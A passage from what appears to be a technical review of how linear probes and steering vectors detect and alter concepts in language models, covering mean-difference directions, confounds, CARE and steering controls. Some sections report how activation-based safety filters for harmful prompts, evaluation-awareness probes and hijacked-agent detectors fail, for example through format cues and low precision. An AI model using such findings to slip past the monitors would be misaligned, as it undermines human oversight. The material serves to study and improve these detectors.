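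Random signs can be unbalanced in a small set. If a fraction p of the differences is reversed, a share 4p(1 − p) of δ's squared length remains after centring, which is all of it at p = 0.5 but 36% at p = 0.1. One version of PCA in *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for steering, avoids this imbalance by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members, so that every pair contributes dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2.

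Balancing the signs keeps δ in the data but doesn't guarantee that δ is the top component. With differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3), the variation specific to each pair (3² = 9) is larger than the shared part (2² = 4), so PCA still returns (0, 1). The mean difference is (2, 0) in all these cases.

In Im and Li's tests, the mean difference steered better than PCA on most datasets. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the PCA direction was almost perpendicular to the difference between the positive and negative activations. Centring may partly explain this, because their formula orients every difference from negative to positive and centring subtracts the mean difference. The result is therefore weaker evidence about PCA with balanced signs.

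### Sign, length and threshold

The mean difference, logistic regression and LDA all give vectors that point towards the positives, because their formulas use the labels. PCA does not determine the sign, since v and −v account for the same variation. *EasySteer* compares the average projections of the two groups and reverses v if the positives have the lower average. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the sign by majority vote over labelled examples, separately at each layer.

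For scoring, researchers usually divide the vector by its length, so (2, 0) becomes (1, 0). For steering, the original length can be useful, because adding the mean difference once moves the average negative activation to the average positive one. The length of a classifier's weight vector has no such meaning. To compare the two directions fairly, Marks and Tegmark rescale each one so that adding it to the average negative activation produces an activation with the same probe score as the average positive one. In the example, (1, −1) already has the right length, because adding it moves the average negative activation from (−1, 0), which scores −1, to (0, −1), which scores 1, the same as the average positive activation.

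The midpoint between the two groups' average scores is a sensible threshold when the groups are equally common and equally spread out, but it isn't always the best one. In the example, moving the threshold from 0 to 2 raises the mean difference's accuracy from 50% to 75%, which happens to equal its AUROC. So low accuracy can be partly due to the threshold, though no threshold would classify all four points correctly with this direction.

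### The best detector may not be the best edit

Suppose a researcher wants to turn the negative activation (1, 2) into a positive one. Adding (2, 0) gives (3, 2), its matching positive. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which scores 1 on the detector, as the real positives do, but isn't one of them. Adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which depends only on the topic, from 2 to 1. Adding a different multiple of (1, −1) wouldn't give (3, 2) either.

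The two directions differ because, as in the "cat" and "happy" example, the stored directions are not perpendicular. Here they are (1, 1) for the topic and (1, 0) for the concept. A detector unaffected by the topic must be perpendicular to (1, 1), while an edit that leaves the topic unchanged must move along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark use this geometry to explain how logistic regression can miss the direction of truth even in a contrast set without confounds. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw the same distinction between the direction that separates two groups and the direction of translation between them. They tried to solve for each separately, but their equations forced the two to be equal.

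In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier and the difference in means as opposite regressions. The classifier predicts the label from the activation. The other regression predicts the activation from the label, and with two labels it gives the difference in means. The researchers compared the two in image networks, where they could insert a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, and record how the activation changed. In every convolutional layer of one network, the mean difference was closer to the recorded change, but the classifier separated the images better. This test somewhat favours the mean difference, because the recorded change is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still a reasonable test of directions used for editing, because an edit is supposed to reproduce that change.

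The evidence from language models is more mixed. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from true and false statements about cities, then used them to make the model label false statements about Spanish words as true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it was in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, they scored 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression scored higher at making the model label true statements as false. The two directions can differ geometrically, but how much that matters depends on the model.

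Detection and steering are related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from the mean difference, LDA and logistic regression on 36 datasets. Steering by the mean difference was more reliable on datasets where positives and negatives were more widely separated, whichever of the three directions was used to measure the separation.

For ablation, the mean difference has a stronger justification. Setting the first number to zero in all four activations leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2) in both groups, so the groups become identical. Removing the component along (1, −1) instead leaves (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) for the positives, and (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5) for the negatives. The positives still have a higher average, so a probe can recover part of the concept. EleutherAI, an AI research group, states the general result that neutralising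 the mean-difference direction is necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear probe could learn about a two-valued concept.

Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to the negatives brings them closer to their matching positives, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This holds for any distribution of pairs with finite averages, but it doesn't cover activations that are already positive. For example, adding (2, 0) to the positive activation (3, 2) gives (5, 2), which lies beyond both groups. When Im and Li steered on questions where the model already favoured the target answer, that answer's average probability fell on all seven datasets, by 7 to 53 percentage points.

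Some edits should affect one group of inputs but not another. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) steers a network that generates simulated pairs of particles called muons, and explains why neither standard formula suits such edits. The mean difference considers only average responses, so large responses to individual pairs can cancel out. The Fisher criterion, on which LDA is based, limits the spread within the group that should remain unchanged, but not its average, so the whole group can shift.

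### What Belrose's theorem guarantees

The examples so far assume that the researcher knows how the model stores the concept. In a post for EleutherAI, Nora Belrose worked out which edit is safest without that knowledge. Suppose later layers compute a value for the concept from an activation h as η(h) = βᵀh + α, where β is unknown. Adding a vector u of length 1 changes this value by uᵀβ, so the edit moves it in the intended direction only if uᵀβ is positive.

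The key assumption is that η predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess would. The labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the model's. It follows that βᵀδ > 0, where δ is the mean difference. If βᵀδ were zero or negative, the positives' average reading would be no higher than the negatives'. With a convex loss, replacing every reading with its group's average can't raise the expected loss. Nor can replacing both group averages with the overall average, because that moves the positives up and the negatives down, if it moves them at all. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption.

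Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 satisfies the assumption once it is suitably scaled and shifted, so the candidates for β fill the half of the space on δ's side. A push along δ raises the reading for every candidate, while a push in any other direction lowers it for some candidates, by an arbitrarily large amount. In this sense, the mean difference is worst-case optimal.

In the four-point example, the model might read the concept along β = (1, 2). That would be a poor choice, but it would satisfy the assumption because the average reading would be 1 for the positives and −1 for the negatives. Adding (1, 0) to an activation would then raise the reading by 1, while adding (1, −1), the perfect detector, would lower it by 1.

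If the researcher knew β, the best step of a given length would be along β. With β = (1, −1), a step of length 1 along β raises the reading by 1.41, while a step of the same length along (1, 0) raises it by 1. The detector's direction can therefore also be the more efficient one for editing, if the model happens to read the concept in the same way.

The theorem assumes that the concept has two values, that its reading is linear in the activations at the edited layer, and that the edit adds the same vector to every activation. The loss must be convex and must fall as the reading moves towards the correct label. The usual classifier losses meet both conditions. The theorem uses the means of the whole distribution, so it doesn't account for sampling error. The later layers of a transformer aren't linear, so the assumption of a linear reading is at best an approximation for small edits.

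Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only the sign of the change. A permitted β can be almost perpendicular to δ, so the effect can be arbitrarily small. The theorem also doesn't limit side effects. If the contrast set confounds honesty with politeness, adding δ may raise the model's reading of honesty and also change politeness. A follow-up post by EleutherAI proves a similar result for erasing a two-valued concept.

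Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how the later layers respond instead of assuming a fixed reading. They define a concept's expression as the total probability of the words associated with it. For a small push v, the change in expression is approximately a product of three quantities:

- how strongly v changes the scores of the possible next words
- how much room the context leaves for the concept to become more or less likely
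- how well the changes line up with the concept's words.

Across four models, the output in a typical context was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 dimensions, around 1% of the residual stream. Mean differences affected the output 26% more strongly than linear probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive dimensions, median steering performance rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and detection fell by only 3%. Many directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well but affect the output very differently.

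They also found that the most effective direction changes with the context, and that the same vector can promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another. In the theorem's terms, β differs between inputs, so even the sign of a single vector's effect may vary.

### When a single direction is too little

A contrast set can vary several things at once, and the difference between its two sets of activations then combines their directions. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Italy" are both true, but only the first names the correct country. Let t be a direction for whether the statement is true and g a direction for whether the country is correct. Subtracting the activations for false statements from those for true ones gives a vector along t + g for plain statements and along t − g for negated ones. If t and g are perpendicular and have equal length, these two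 "truth directions" are perpendicular.

Marks and Tegmark observed nearly this at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B. The directions from plain and negated statements were opposite in earlier layers, as they would be if only g were present, and aligned in later layers, as they would be if t dominated. Combining both kinds of statement in one contrast set cancels g.

Schouten and Bloem gave their method all four versions of each statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". From Llama-2-7B's activations, it recovered three perpendicular directions: one for the truth of the whole statement, one for the truth of the statement without "not", and one for the presence of "not". Each direction separated the statements by a property one can name, which is more informative than the number of directions, since four group averages can't span more than three dimensions.

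For a concept with k values, the average activations can differ along up to k − 1 dimensions, and a researcher has to remove all of these to erase the concept from linear probes. For the seven days of the week, that could mean removing six dimensions.

Other concepts may need several directions because the model responds to them nonlinearly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines when a model reports that someone has added a concept vector to its activations. If reporting depended on one direction, for two concepts A and B, at most one of A − B and B − A could trigger a report. After removing the mean difference between vectors that triggered reports and vectors that didn't, the experimenters found three more perpendicular directions. Each triggered reports, and pushing either way along a direction could do so, which a score along a single line can't reproduce.

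Beaglehole and colleagues look for several directions from the start. They train a nonlinear predictor f on labelled activations and compute

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

the average, over n activations, of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. M's leading eigenvectors are therefore the directions that most affect the prediction. They then retrain the predictor with M as its measure of distance, and repeat. For a linear probe the gradient is w everywhere, so M gives back only w. For a nonlinear predictor the gradient changes from one activation to another, and M can have several important eigenvectors.

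A subspace found this way contains the reverse of every direction in it, which isn't always what a researcher wants. Suppose a model represented refusal of harmful requests with a direction a and refusal of impossible requests with a direction b. Adding any positive combination of a and b would make refusal more likely, but adding −a would not. The set of all positive combinations is a cone, which suits a concept that has several variants but no meaningful reverse.

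A cone can also represent all the directions that fit a contrast set. In the four-point example, every direction (1, −c) with c between 0.5 and 1.5 classifies all four activations correctly, but logistic regression returns only c = 1. A researcher could instead keep a probability distribution over the probes, for instance with all these values of c equally likely. On a new activation such as (20, 18), the single probe gives a score of 2, twice the score of the positives in the contrast set. This high score is misleading, because only 61% of the probes in the distribution classify the activation as positive.

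## Testing whether the direction still detects the concept in new settings

A direction can sort the contrast set correctly by tracking a confound, which is any property other than the concept that differs between the two sides. The formulas for computing directions cannot distinguish a confound from the concept, because both separate the labels. Researchers therefore test a direction on data in which the concept and its likely confounds no longer occur together.

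### Held-out examples and unfamiliar formats

The simplest check is to score examples that were not used to compute the direction. This catches overfitting but misses most confounds, because held-out examples from the same source usually share them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones, with each kind drawn from different datasets. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98% for every model they tried.

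Accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. One classifier for Llama-3.1-70B was trained on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful questions from ForbiddenQuestions. It correctly passed 94.6% of the ordinary instructions in a third dataset, but it flagged only 0.5% and 0.4% of the prompts in two new sets of harmful requests. These figures depend on the classifier's threshold. The harmful prompts might still have scored higher than the ordinary ones, and computing the AUROC would have shown this. But a filter in use has a fixed threshold, and this one would have let through nearly every prompt in these tests.

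A more informative check varies the concept and the suspected confound separately. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied it to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chatbot conversations, so the probes might detect a benchmark's layout, such as a list of answer options, rather than whether the model is being tested. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests in benchmark format. The usual kind of probe, applied to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, classified 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests, but none of the test prompts in conversational form.

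Training on all four combinations of purpose and format cut the false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2%. However, this probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. In support of this, the probe classified no prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are safety benchmarks.

A probe trained on short prompts can also fail on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained on short prompts because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much, and existing kinds of probe then did poorly on long prompts. Averaging scores over tokens can cause this. If ten tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 990 tokens score 0, the average is only 0.05.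 One of the new designs uses the highest score instead, and it did better on long prompts. The researchers also measured errors separately on nine test sets, including long ordinary prompts, attacks spread over several turns, and known jailbreaks, so that they could see a failure on one set even if the average was good.

### Hard negatives, word counts and shuffled labels

A hard negative lacks the concept but resembles a positive example. For the Gemini probes, the natural hard negatives are questions about defending against cyberattacks, which use most of the same words as questions about carrying them out. Wang and colleagues used harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and their classifiers flagged 40 to 80% of these prompts.

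They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labeled only 8 to 37% of these prompts harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts to remove the original form, the classifiers labeled 83 to 100% harmless. The classifiers evidently relied heavily on the form of the request.

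An easier check is to train a classifier on the words alone, without activations, and compare its performance with the direction's. The classifier often uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks. For sentiment it reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations, probably because word counts misrepresent phrases such as "not bad". In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the baseline was within 0.01 to 0.03 of probes on a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 of probes on a Llama model.

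If the word counter does as well as the direction, the test set can't show whether the direction represents the concept or just vocabulary, so the researcher needs texts whose words mislead. Some probes do detect more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 queries with misleading words to test probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word counter trained on synthetic conversations also did much worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets.

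With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of its training data. But a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on held-out data. If it does better, information is probably leaking between the training and test sets. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports this control for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions. Chance was 10.0%, shuffled labels gave 10.6%, a baseline using word counts (TF-IDF) gave 54.6%, and the real probe gave 63.6%. The real probe beat shuffled labels by 53 percentage points but beat word counts by only 9.

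Shuffling the labels cannot expose a confound, because it also breaks the link between the confound and the label. A variant can expose one confound, word identity. To test a part-of-speech probe, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives each word one random label, so every "of" might be labelled a verb. A probe that only memorised words would do as well with these labels as with the real ones.

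### When the concept is rare

Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but many concepts worth detecting are rare. Suppose 1% of texts have a concept, and a detector flags 90% of those texts and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 texts, it flags 90 of the 100 with the concept and 495 of the 9,900 without it. Only 90 of the 585 flagged texts, or about 15%, have the concept.

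The share of alarms that are right is called precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated images, gives the general formula:

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of texts with the concept, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. With π = 1% and h = 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% before even half the alarms were right. The AUROC gives no warning of this, because it compares one positive example with one negative example at a time and so doesn't depend on how common the positives are.

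*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect for attacks that take over AI agents. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. Precision was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard, so a precision figure means little without a description of the negatives.

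In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) report the hit rate at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of negatives. This is a stricter measure than AUROC, but if only 1% of texts had the concept, about half the alarms would be false even with a perfect hit rate. They also found that training on many negatives can partly make up for having few positives. With one to ten spam emails, training on 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equally small number raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes. On text-message spam, AUROC rose by only 0.012 and the hit rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

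One practical response is to send doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. When Kramár and colleagues used a probe but passed 8% of prompts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

### CARE and the reversed confound

Removing a confound from the test data shows whether a direction still works without it, and reversing the confound also shows whether the direction was tracking it. Karlekar and colleagues used reversal to test their method, CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction). They label every training example with the concept and with its environment, their term for a context in which the concept appears.

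In their grammar task, the concept is whether a subject is singular or plural, and the environment is whether it is plain ("The grandfather") or has a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In training, 95% of singular subjects were plain and 95% of plural subjects had a relative clause, so the share of examples that broke this pattern, ρ, was 0.05. They tested the directions at ρ = 0.05, at 0.50, where clause type does not predict number, and at 0.95, where the pattern is reversed. With equally many singular and plural subjects, the correlations between number and clause type are 0.9, 0 and −0.9.

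The table gives accuracy in percent for layer 10 of GPT-2.

| Method | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
| V-REx (one direction, penalised for uneven losses) | 93.6 | 58.5 | 22.3 |
| CARE, shared direction only | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 99.7 | 92.0 | 85.9 |

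If the difference in means had carried no information about number, it would have scored about 50% on the reversed test. It was wrong 94% of the time, so it must have tracked something that nearly always gave the wrong answer there, and clause type fits. A detector of clause type alone would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference in means also had exactly the same three scores at another layer of GPT-2 and in two other models, as one would expect if it sorted the sentences purely by clause type.

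Simple arithmetic explains how this happens. Suppose plural subjects add a vector c to the activation and singular subjects subtract it, while relative clauses add e and plain subjects subtract it. The average plural activation minus the average singular one is

2c + 2(1 − 2ρ)e,

or 2c + 1.8e at ρ = 0.05. Clause type dominates if e is much longer than c. That is plausible here, because the activation comes from the last token, which is a noun in "The grandfather" and a verb in "The grandfather that the father visits". At ρ = 0.50, e would cancel.

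CARE fits a shared vector w₀ for all environments and another vector w_z for each environment z. It then removes the component of w_z along w₀, which leaves a residual r_z perpendicular to w₀. For example, if w₀ = (1, 0) and w_z = (2, 1), the residual is (0, 1). With w₀ and r_z scaled to length 1, the score for an activation h is

c_z = w₀·h + r_z·h + b,

where b is a constant. If the environment is unknown at test time, the user can leave out r_z and rely on the shared direction.

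The method chooses its vectors by minimising

L = λ₁ avg ℓ(c_z, y) + λ₂ avg ℓ(r_z·h, y) + λ₃Ω.

Here y is the concept label, ℓ is the loss used in logistic regression, and each average gives every environment equal weight. The first term rewards correct predictions from the shared direction and the residual together. The second rewards residuals that can predict the label on their own. The optional penalty Ω discourages a shared direction that works better in some environments than in others. One version of Ω is the highest environment loss minus the average loss, so losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in two environments give a penalty of 0.2.

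Karlekar and colleagues chose the weights using validation data with the same pattern as the training data, without using the reversed test data. For layer 10 of GPT-2, they selected λ₂ = 0, so the results in the table don't depend on the second term.

At least one of the two forms of CARE was significantly more accurate than every competing method in 28 of 30 comparisons across three tasks. But the comparisons omit an obvious method, which is to use the environment labels to take the difference in means separately for plain subjects and for subjects with relative clauses, then average the two differences, so that clause type cancels. This estimate would be noisy because only about 15 of the 600 training examples would be singular subjects with relative clauses, but comparing it with CARE would show how much CARE's more elaborate procedure adds.

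### Where CARE transfers and where it fails

The second task was to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The two environments were direct requests and disguised ones, such as role-play. Karlekar and colleagues trained the directions on one dataset and tested them on 400 prompts from another, WildGuard. For Gemma-2B, the difference in means classified 65.2% of the prompts correctly, and CARE's shared direction classified 79.7% correctly. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.7% at layer 10 and from 61.0% to 67.9% at layer 15.

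On the reversed version of this task, CARE's shared direction scored 44.5% at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B. That is much better than the 24.0% for the difference in means but still below chance, so the shared direction probably still tracked the disguise to some extent. At layer 15, it scored 51.5%. In the third task, detecting toxic statements about social groups, the shared direction scored lower than the difference in means at layer 9 of GPT-2 even without a shift (63.9% against 70.8%).

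Adding the residual can bring the confound back. On the reversed grammar test in Ministral-3B, the shared direction scored 79.4% alone but 6.1% with the residual, almost the same as the difference in means. This is probably because nearly all the plain subjects in training were singular, so the residual for plain subjects could reduce the loss by adding a roughly constant amount that favours "singular", whatever the subject.

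CARE also requires researchers to name the environments in advance, and a researcher who never suspected clause type wouldn't have labelled it. But the labels may contribute less to the shared direction than the design suggests. Karlekar and colleagues retrained CARE after flipping half the clause-type labels at random, which removes all information about clause type from the labels. At layer 10 of GPT-2, the shared direction then scored 88.0% on the reversed test, compared with 83.5% with correct labels. They kept the weights they had chosen with correct labels, so those labels still influenced the result indirectly, but much of the advantage over logistic regression must come from some other part of the fitting procedure, perhaps the fixed length of the vectors.

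### A confound or a different encoding

A direction can also fail in a new setting because the network represents the concept differently there. Suppose stories have the activation (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, while news reports have (0, 1) with it and (0, −1) without it. The direction learned from stories is (1, 0), which gives every news report a score of 0, even though the stories contained no confound. Adding more stories won't help, but training on both kinds of text gives (1, 1), which scores texts with the concept at 1 and texts without it at −1 in both settings.

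Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including empirical, logical and fictional ones. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there was a direction that worked across all of them, but training on a single kind of statement had not found it.

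They then removed several such general directions from the activations and trained new probes on individual datasets. Each probe still detected truth in its own dataset but was near chance on the others. This is consistent with the model encoding truth in partly separate ways, but a confound specific to each dataset would produce the same pattern.

The cosine similarity between two probes predicted transfer only moderately well, explaining 56% of the variation in AUROC. It counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, but the activations varied mostly along fewer than 100 of them. Weighting the dimensions by how the test activations vary raised the figure to 98%. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not very surprising. Computing it requires a probe trained on the new setting, which a researcher may not have.

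If the problem is a confound, adding hard negatives or the missing combinations, such as user requests in benchmark format, can break its link with the label. A single direction may then be enough. If the model encodes the concept differently across contexts, the contrast set needs examples from every context, and sometimes no single direction will work. For example, if texts with the concept had the activation (1, 0) in stories and (−1, 0) in news reports, with the reverse for texts without it, any direction that worked for stories would be wrong for news. Requiring one invariant direction would discard the information that separates the texts, so the detector would need a separate direction for each context and a way to tell which context applies.

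Karlekar and colleagues tested this distinction on artificial activations with a known structure, again reversing the link between label and environment. When the environment was only a confound, logistic regression reached 99.7% accuracy, as good as CARE. When the two environments had conflicting concept directions, logistic regression fell to 54.1%, while CARE with the correct residuals reached 92 to 96%. Giving each example the residual from the wrong environment barely changed accuracy in the confound case but reduced it sharply when the directions conflicted, so researchers can swap residuals to tell which problem they have.

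### Code correctness

The contrast set also largely determined the result in the study of code correctness by Ribeiro and colleagues. They compared 576 combinations of model, test set, source of training programs and method of computing the direction, and measured how often each direction picked the correct program out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, directions averaged 52% when the training programs came from the same benchmark, 35% when they came from another benchmark, and 22% when they came from a set generated by a language model. The drop was smaller on HumanEval, where the corresponding averages were 50%, 43% and 42%.

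In each pair of the original contrast set, the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one was a language model's failed attempt, so the two could also differ in algorithm, structure and variable names. To remove these differences, Ribeiro and colleagues paired programs with the deliberately broken copies mentioned earlier. Each copy had one small edit, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign, and failed the benchmark's tests.

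Directions from these pairs distinguished unseen originals from their edited copies with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench. But when used to pick the correct program out of four, they were right 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions from the original contrast set. The poor choice of layer explains only part of this gap, because accuracy with the best layer for each was still 36.8% and 61.6%, respectively.

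The original contrast set may have had an unfair advantage because its directions could have separated reference solutions from a language model's code, which would help if the four candidates differed in the same way. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the edited programs while preserving the error. This made the incorrect programs look more like a model's work, but accuracy stayed at 19.0%, which counts against this explanation.

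Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program is different from judging an independent attempt. On HumanEval, using minimal pairs lowered performance by only about 5 percentage points, so the size of the gap between the two depends on the programs. Minimal pairs remove confounds, but they can also narrow the concept to the one kind of difference that the edits introduce. A contrast set for a practical detector therefore needs to include the kinds of mistakes that the detector will encounter.

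## Testing whether the direction affects what the model does

A direction can detect a concept perfectly even if the model never uses the information along that direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both equal to 1 when a text is about money and −1 when it isn't, and the later layers use only the first. A probe along (0, 1) has an AUROC of 1, but changing the second number has no effect on the output. The two numbers always agree, so no set of labelled texts can show which one the model uses. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

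### Directional derivatives

The gentlest test asks what an extremely small change would do. Let g(h) be the score that the later layers compute for some output, such as the class "zebra". The directional derivative along a unit vector v is

S = lim (ε→0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h)·v,

the rate at which g rises as the activation moves along v. If ∇g(h) = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.004.

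Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied this test to image networks. To get a direction for stripes, they trained a linear classifier to separate activations on striped images from activations on random images. They then computed S for every image of a class and reported the fraction with S above zero as a score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8.

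Even a set of images chosen at random yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, with new random images as the negative set each time, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. This test eliminated one result, in which dots had seemed important for recognising zebras at one layer. Retraining guards against an unlucky negative set but not against a confound in the positive images, which stay the same. If every striped image showed fabric, all 500 directions could represent fabric rather than stripes.

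They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it depended on how accurate the captions had been in training. The method's scores followed the same pattern, which is better evidence for the method than finding that stripes matter for zebras.

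The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as a derivative of 10. A derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and a larger change can have a very different effect.

### Steering and ablation

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and ablation replaces it with h − (h·v)v. Suppose the later layers compute g(h) = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 5), which stays at zero until the two numbers add up to more than 5. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the tests give these results:

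| Test | Text without the concept, h = (1, 2) | Text with the concept, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| g with no change | 0 | 2 |
| Directional derivative | 0 | 1.4 |
| g after steering, α = 1 | 0 | 3.4 |
| g after steering, α = 5 | 5 | 9 |
| g after steering, α = −5 | 0 | 0 |
| g after ablation | 0 | 0 |

On the text without the concept, the derivative and the weak push show no effect from the direction, and only the strong push shows one. Ablation is informative only on the text with the concept, where it lowers g from 2 to 0. Steering tests whether adding the component is enough to produce an effect, while ablation tests whether the model's existing output depends on it.

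The model may use a direction even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose the later layers in the money example used whichever of the two numbers was larger. Setting either number to zero on a money text would leave the result at 1, although the model uses both. Ablation can also have an effect just because it moves the projection outside its normal range. If projections on ordinary texts lie between 8 and 12, setting the projection to the average of 10 would disturb the activation less than setting it to zero.

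### Controls

Almost any large push changes a model's output, so the usual control is to push equally far along random directions. But vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) compared steering along directions in which the model's output-word vectors vary a lot with steering along directions in which they vary little. The low-variance directions caused less interference in four of five models, though the size of the difference depended on the steering strength.

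Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, scaled every vector to have the same effect on the model's next-word probabilities for unrelated prompts, instead of giving every vector the same length. They measured this effect by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, built from 128 pairs. It raised the score of the desired answer, relative to the alternative, by 4.23. Random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much, and none of the 320 tested raised it as much as the real direction.

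Outperforming random directions is only weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the real direction, so this comparison doesn't test vectors that partly resemble it. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. A direction for a related concept or a confound could therefore pass the same test.

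A stricter control keeps the contrast pairs but swaps the positive and negative members of randomly chosen pairs before averaging the differences. Four of 320 directions made this way had a larger effect than the real one. But swapping doesn't remove the concept as thoroughly as one might expect, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with the real direction. With pair differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), for example, random signs give an average of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), so a quarter of the draws reproduce the original direction exactly. Adding pairs makes the shuffled average shorter, but scaling it back up to the matched strength undoes this. Luo and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of these cosines as

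A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i, u is the unit vector along the mean difference, and rms is the root mean square. For their contrast set A was 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58. They recommend publishing these cosines with the test result, so that readers can see how much of the original direction the control retains.

Reversing the vector checks for general disruption, which would tend to move the score the same way whichever sign the vector had. In this experiment, the original vector changed the score by 4.23 and the reversed vector changed it by −3.90. The average of these changes is only 0.17, so nearly all of the effect depended on the sign.

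Steering tests on written answers also need separate scores for the concept, relevance and fluency. A researcher trying to reduce sycophancy who measured only sycophancy would count gibberish as a success, because it expresses none. The harmonic mean that Scherbakov and colleagues used gives a low score to such answers, because ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, while an ordinary average would give 1.33. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, gave every degraded answer the worst possible concept score, which was the lowest when they were promoting the concept and the highest when they were suppressing it.

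### Early interventions on truth

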